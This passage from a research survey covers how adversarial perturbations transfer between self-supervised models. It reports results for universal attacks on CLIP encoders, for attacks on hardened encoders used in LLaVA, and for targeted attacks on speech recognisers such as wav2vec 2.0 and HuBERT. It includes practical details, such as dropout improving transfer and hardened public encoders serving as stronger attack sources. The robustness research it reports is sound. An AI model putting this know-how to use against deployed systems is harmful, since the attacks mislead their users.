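where R_i is a running average of how similar encoder i's clean and perturbed features still are, n_i is the number of times the attack has chosen that encoder, and n is the total number of choices. This favours encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool and encoders that it has rarely tried.

The targets were nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, and the perturbation budget was 12/255. The table shows the share of clean zero-shot accuracy that the targets lost. The last row is Meta-UAP, an earlier attack generated using supervised ImageNet classifiers.

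| Sources | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One CLIP encoder | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| Pool of 16 CLIP encoders | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| Pool of 32 | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| Pool of 64 | 63.4% | 75.6% |
| Three supervised classifiers | 30.9% | 50.8% |

Most of the gain in *X-Transfer Attacks* came from having 16 different encoders instead of one, though the paper credits much of it to its rule for choosing encoders. Choosing at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, 2.3 points less than using the rule.

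Attacks from the three supervised classifiers did about as much damage as the attack from one CLIP encoder, so CLIP's different training objective gave it little protection. Attacks also transfer from CLIP to ordinary classifiers. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used only CLIP to make universal perturbations, which led ordinary classifiers to choose the attacker's class for 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67.1% of ImageNet images.

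The pattern from the largest pool also lowered the captioning scores of vision-language models on COCO photographs, by 53% for OpenFlamingo, 30% for LLaVA, 64% for BLIP-2 and 29% for MiniGPT-4. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder, as do BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, but the drops within each pair differ by a factor of about two. The parts after the encoder therefore affect how much an attack on the features lowers the score, although the models also use different image resolutions.

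The perturbations seem to reflect what the encoders learned from their training data. Many look like buildings mixed with meaningless text, but those made with CLIP encoders fine-tuned on satellite photographs looked like satellite photographs, even when the attacker computed them on ImageNet pictures. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer better than the idea that each attack exploits accidental flaws in one network.

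### How well hardened CLIP encoders resist

*X-Transfer Attacks* also tested TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 2/255. The table shows the average share of clean accuracy they lost on the eight datasets.

| Perturbation | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change limited to 12/255 | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Small Euclidean length, no fixed limit | 27.0% | 58.3% |
| Visible patch | 95.8% | 96.2% |

Both encoders resist the first kind of perturbation well, even though its budget is six times the one used in their training. TeCoA loses about half as much as FARE. FARE ranked higher in the captioning test, where clean quality determined the order.

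Which encoder remains more accurate depends on the dataset. Combining these losses with Schlarmann and colleagues' clean accuracies gives rough estimates of accuracy under the first attack. On CIFAR-10, TeCoA would be about 84% accurate and FARE 77%. On pictures of car models, TeCoA would be about 48% accurate and FARE 67%, because fine-tuning had already lowered TeCoA's accuracy there far more than the attack does.

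All the sources in this test were undefended encoders, but Wang and colleagues also included hardened ones. They built four versions of LLaVA with different image encoders: CLIP, TeCoA, FARE and SimCLIP, which also hardens CLIP without labels. They attacked each version with PGD at 4/255 and tested the resulting images on the others. They used 500 images with questions that every version had answered correctly. The table shows how often the attack changed the answer, with white-box results in parentheses.

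| Source | CLIP target | TeCoA target | FARE target | SimCLIP target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | (35.0%) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | (13.8%) | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 7.0% | (13.8%) | 11.6% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 6.0% | 11.8% | (12.8%) |

Attacks made on ordinary CLIP almost never work on the hardened encoders, which matches Schlarmann and colleagues' result. Attacks made on one hardened encoder do work on others. Between FARE and SimCLIP, they succeed 86% to 91% as often as a white-box attack on the same target, and between TeCoA and either of the other two, 43% to 51% as often.

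Encoders hardened without labels thus seem to share more weaknesses with each other than with one hardened using labels, as was the case for RoCL, ACL and SwARo. Differences in pre-training can't explain this, because all three hardened encoders started from the same architecture, but the reason may be that FARE and SimCLIP are similar methods. Without a second encoder hardened using labels, the table can't show whether TeCoA is safer in general or was only tested on attacks from less similar models.

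Wang and colleagues also compared the encoders' gradients. For each pixel value, they recorded whether a small increase would raise the loss, lower it or hardly affect it. The resulting maps for the hardened encoders resembled each other but had almost nothing in common with the map for ordinary CLIP. This agrees with the explanation that attacks transfer better between models whose gradients align.

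The success rates in the table are probably too low. PGD changed the answers of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP only 35% of the time. At the same budget, Schlarmann and colleagues' longer series of white-box attacks cut that model's accuracy on the same benchmark from 74.5% to zero. A stronger attack on the hardened sources might also transfer better.

Attacks made on hardened encoders can also transfer better to ordinary models than attacks made on ordinary encoders. *VEAttack* (2025) attacked models that match images with captions. Replacing ordinary CLIP with the hardened encoder FARE as the source raised its success rate from 16.6% to 35.4% against ALBEF, an image-text model with a different design, and from 44.1% to 55.2% against a convolutional CLIP. Springer and colleagues had found the same pattern with supervised sources. A public hardened encoder therefore gives attackers a better source,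 even though it protects its users against attacks made on ordinary CLIP.

### Targeted attacks on speech recognisers

Many speech recognisers also start from a self-supervised encoder. During pre-training, wav2vec 2.0 hides parts of a recording and learns to pick the correct representation of each hidden part from several alternatives, which makes it a contrastive method. HuBERT instead predicts which cluster of sounds each hidden part belongs to. Developers then fine-tune either encoder on transcribed speech.

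In a targeted attack on a speech recogniser, the attacker tries to make it output a particular sentence. This is much harder than making an image classifier output one of ten labels, because there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words. Abdullah and colleagues reported in 2021 that such attacks didn't transfer even between two recognisers whose training differed only in the random seed.

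Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that they do transfer between self-supervised recognisers. They perturbed 85 short recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, using wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together as sources. In audio, the signal-to-noise ratio takes the place of the perturbation budget:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

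The attacks' signal-to-noise ratio averaged 30 decibels, so the recording had 1,000 times as much energy as the perturbation. The table shows results for some of the target models. Targeted success is the share of the attacker's sentence that the target model transcribed correctly, and untargeted success is the word error rate against the true sentence, capped at 100%.

| Target | Pre-training audio | Targeted | Untargeted |
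|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | Audiobooks, 60,000 hours | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec, large | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 66.0% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 50.7% | 100% |
| WavLM, base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 19.7% | 100% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |

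The attacker could control much of the output of the self-supervised recognisers, especially those pre-trained on the same kind of audio as the source models. The recognisers without self-supervised pre-training didn't produce the attacker's sentence, but they still got most words wrong, so their advantage is mainly against targeted attacks.

### The comparison with and without pre-training

These recognisers differ in more than pre-training, so Olivier and colleagues ran a more controlled test with wav2vec 2.0 alone. They compared networks pre-trained on 60,000 hours of audio, on 960 hours, or not at all, and used a simpler attack with one source model at a time. All the networks in the table below learned to transcribe from the same 960 hours of labelled speech. The scores are based on characters instead of words, and Olivier and colleagues treat anything above about 20% as a partial success,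 since unrelated sentences can match that closely by chance.

| Source | Base, 960 h | Large, 960 h | Large, 60,000 h | Base, none | Large, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 h | – | 44.6% | 29.2% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Large, 960 h | 47.1% | – | 25.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Large, 60,000 h | 44.7% | 37.3% | – | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Base, none | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.6% | – | 22.9% |
| Large, none | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 19.1% | – |

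Attacks transfer between pre-trained networks, but hardly at all between a pre-trained network and one trained from scratch, or between two networks trained from scratch. Sharing an architecture and labelled data is therefore not enough for attacks to transfer.

The networks trained from scratch were also worse at transcription, with word error rates of 9% to 11% compared with 2% to 3% for the others. To check whether this mattered, Olivier and colleagues added a pre-trained base network fine-tuned on only 10 hours of labelled speech. Its error rate of 11.1% was close to the 11.3% of the base network trained from scratch, but it was more vulnerable as a target. Attacks from the two large pre-trained sources scored about 43% against it and only 7% to 11% against the network trained from scratch.

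It is less effective as a source of attacks. Attacks made on it scored 13.5% and 5.7% against the two large pre-trained networks, so the other pre-trained sources may be stronger partly because they transcribe better.

Whether a model was pre-trained mattered more than how it was pre-trained. In a separate test, attacks made on HuBERT scored 71.8% against wav2vec 2.0, and attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 scored 49.3% against HuBERT. Li and colleagues had found that image attacks rarely transfer between encoders trained with different objectives, but their encoders also differed in architecture. The two speech models have nearly identical architectures, which may help attacks transfer.

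### Shared features as a possible cause

Olivier and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes networks learn more of the same features. Speech is highly redundant, so a recogniser trained only to transcribe can ignore much of the sound, and two such recognisers may rely on different parts of it. A network trained to predict hidden parts of a recording needs to learn nearly everything in it. An attack with a more exact goal has to change more features, so the source and target models need to have more in common.

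Two experiments tested the last step. In the first, attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier tried to control its most probable class, then its top two classes in order, and so on. The transfer rate fell from above 30% to nearly 10%, the level of chance, while white-box success stayed above 95%. The second experiment used five small speech recognisers trained without self-supervised pre-training. Attacks that only added the word "But" to the start of a sentence transferred 18% of the time on average.

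Both results support the claim that more exact attacks are harder to transfer. Neither measures whether self-supervised networks share more features, which is the pre-training part of the explanation. Similar pre-training audio could also account for some of the effect, since targeted attacks succeeded much less often on networks pre-trained on other recordings.

Transfer also depends on the attack method. Olivier and colleagues used dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each step, in the source model during the attack. Without dropout, the attack fooled the source faster but no longer transferred. Dropout probably helps for the same reason that random image transformations help in attacks on image classifiers.

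### Later work on speech

Two papers from 2026 confirm that attacks transfer between self-supervised recognisers. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) trained a generator to produce the attacks and found that they transferred both ways between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Its attacks were stronger when made on wav2vec 2.0, whereas HuBERT was the better source in Olivier and colleagues' tests. The best source model seems to depend on the attack, as it does for images.

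*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) generated its attacks on Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on transcribed speech. Most existing attacks transferred poorly from Whisper to the self-supervised models wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. A new attack transferred better. It directly changes the features of a self-supervised encoder and then turns them back into sound, so its success doesn't show that Whisper shares weaknesses with the targets.

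Developers who fine-tune a public recogniser face the same problem as those who build image classifiers on a public encoder. In Olivier and colleagues' tests, attacks between networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights scored between 43% and 81%. *TransferBreaker* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method meant to stop attacks made on the public model from working on the fine-tuned one. It also notes that transfer in speech recognition depends heavily on architecture, so the results for wav2vec 2.0 and its relatives may not apply to recognisers with other architectures.

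Researchers have also begun to harden the speech encoders themselves. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) hardens wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM and tests them at the same 30 decibels. "Transferable" in the title refers to robustness that is meant to carry over to tasks such as recognising speakers and emotions. All the attacks are white-box, so the results don't show whether attacks made on one hardened speech encoder also work on another, as they do with hardened CLIP encoders.
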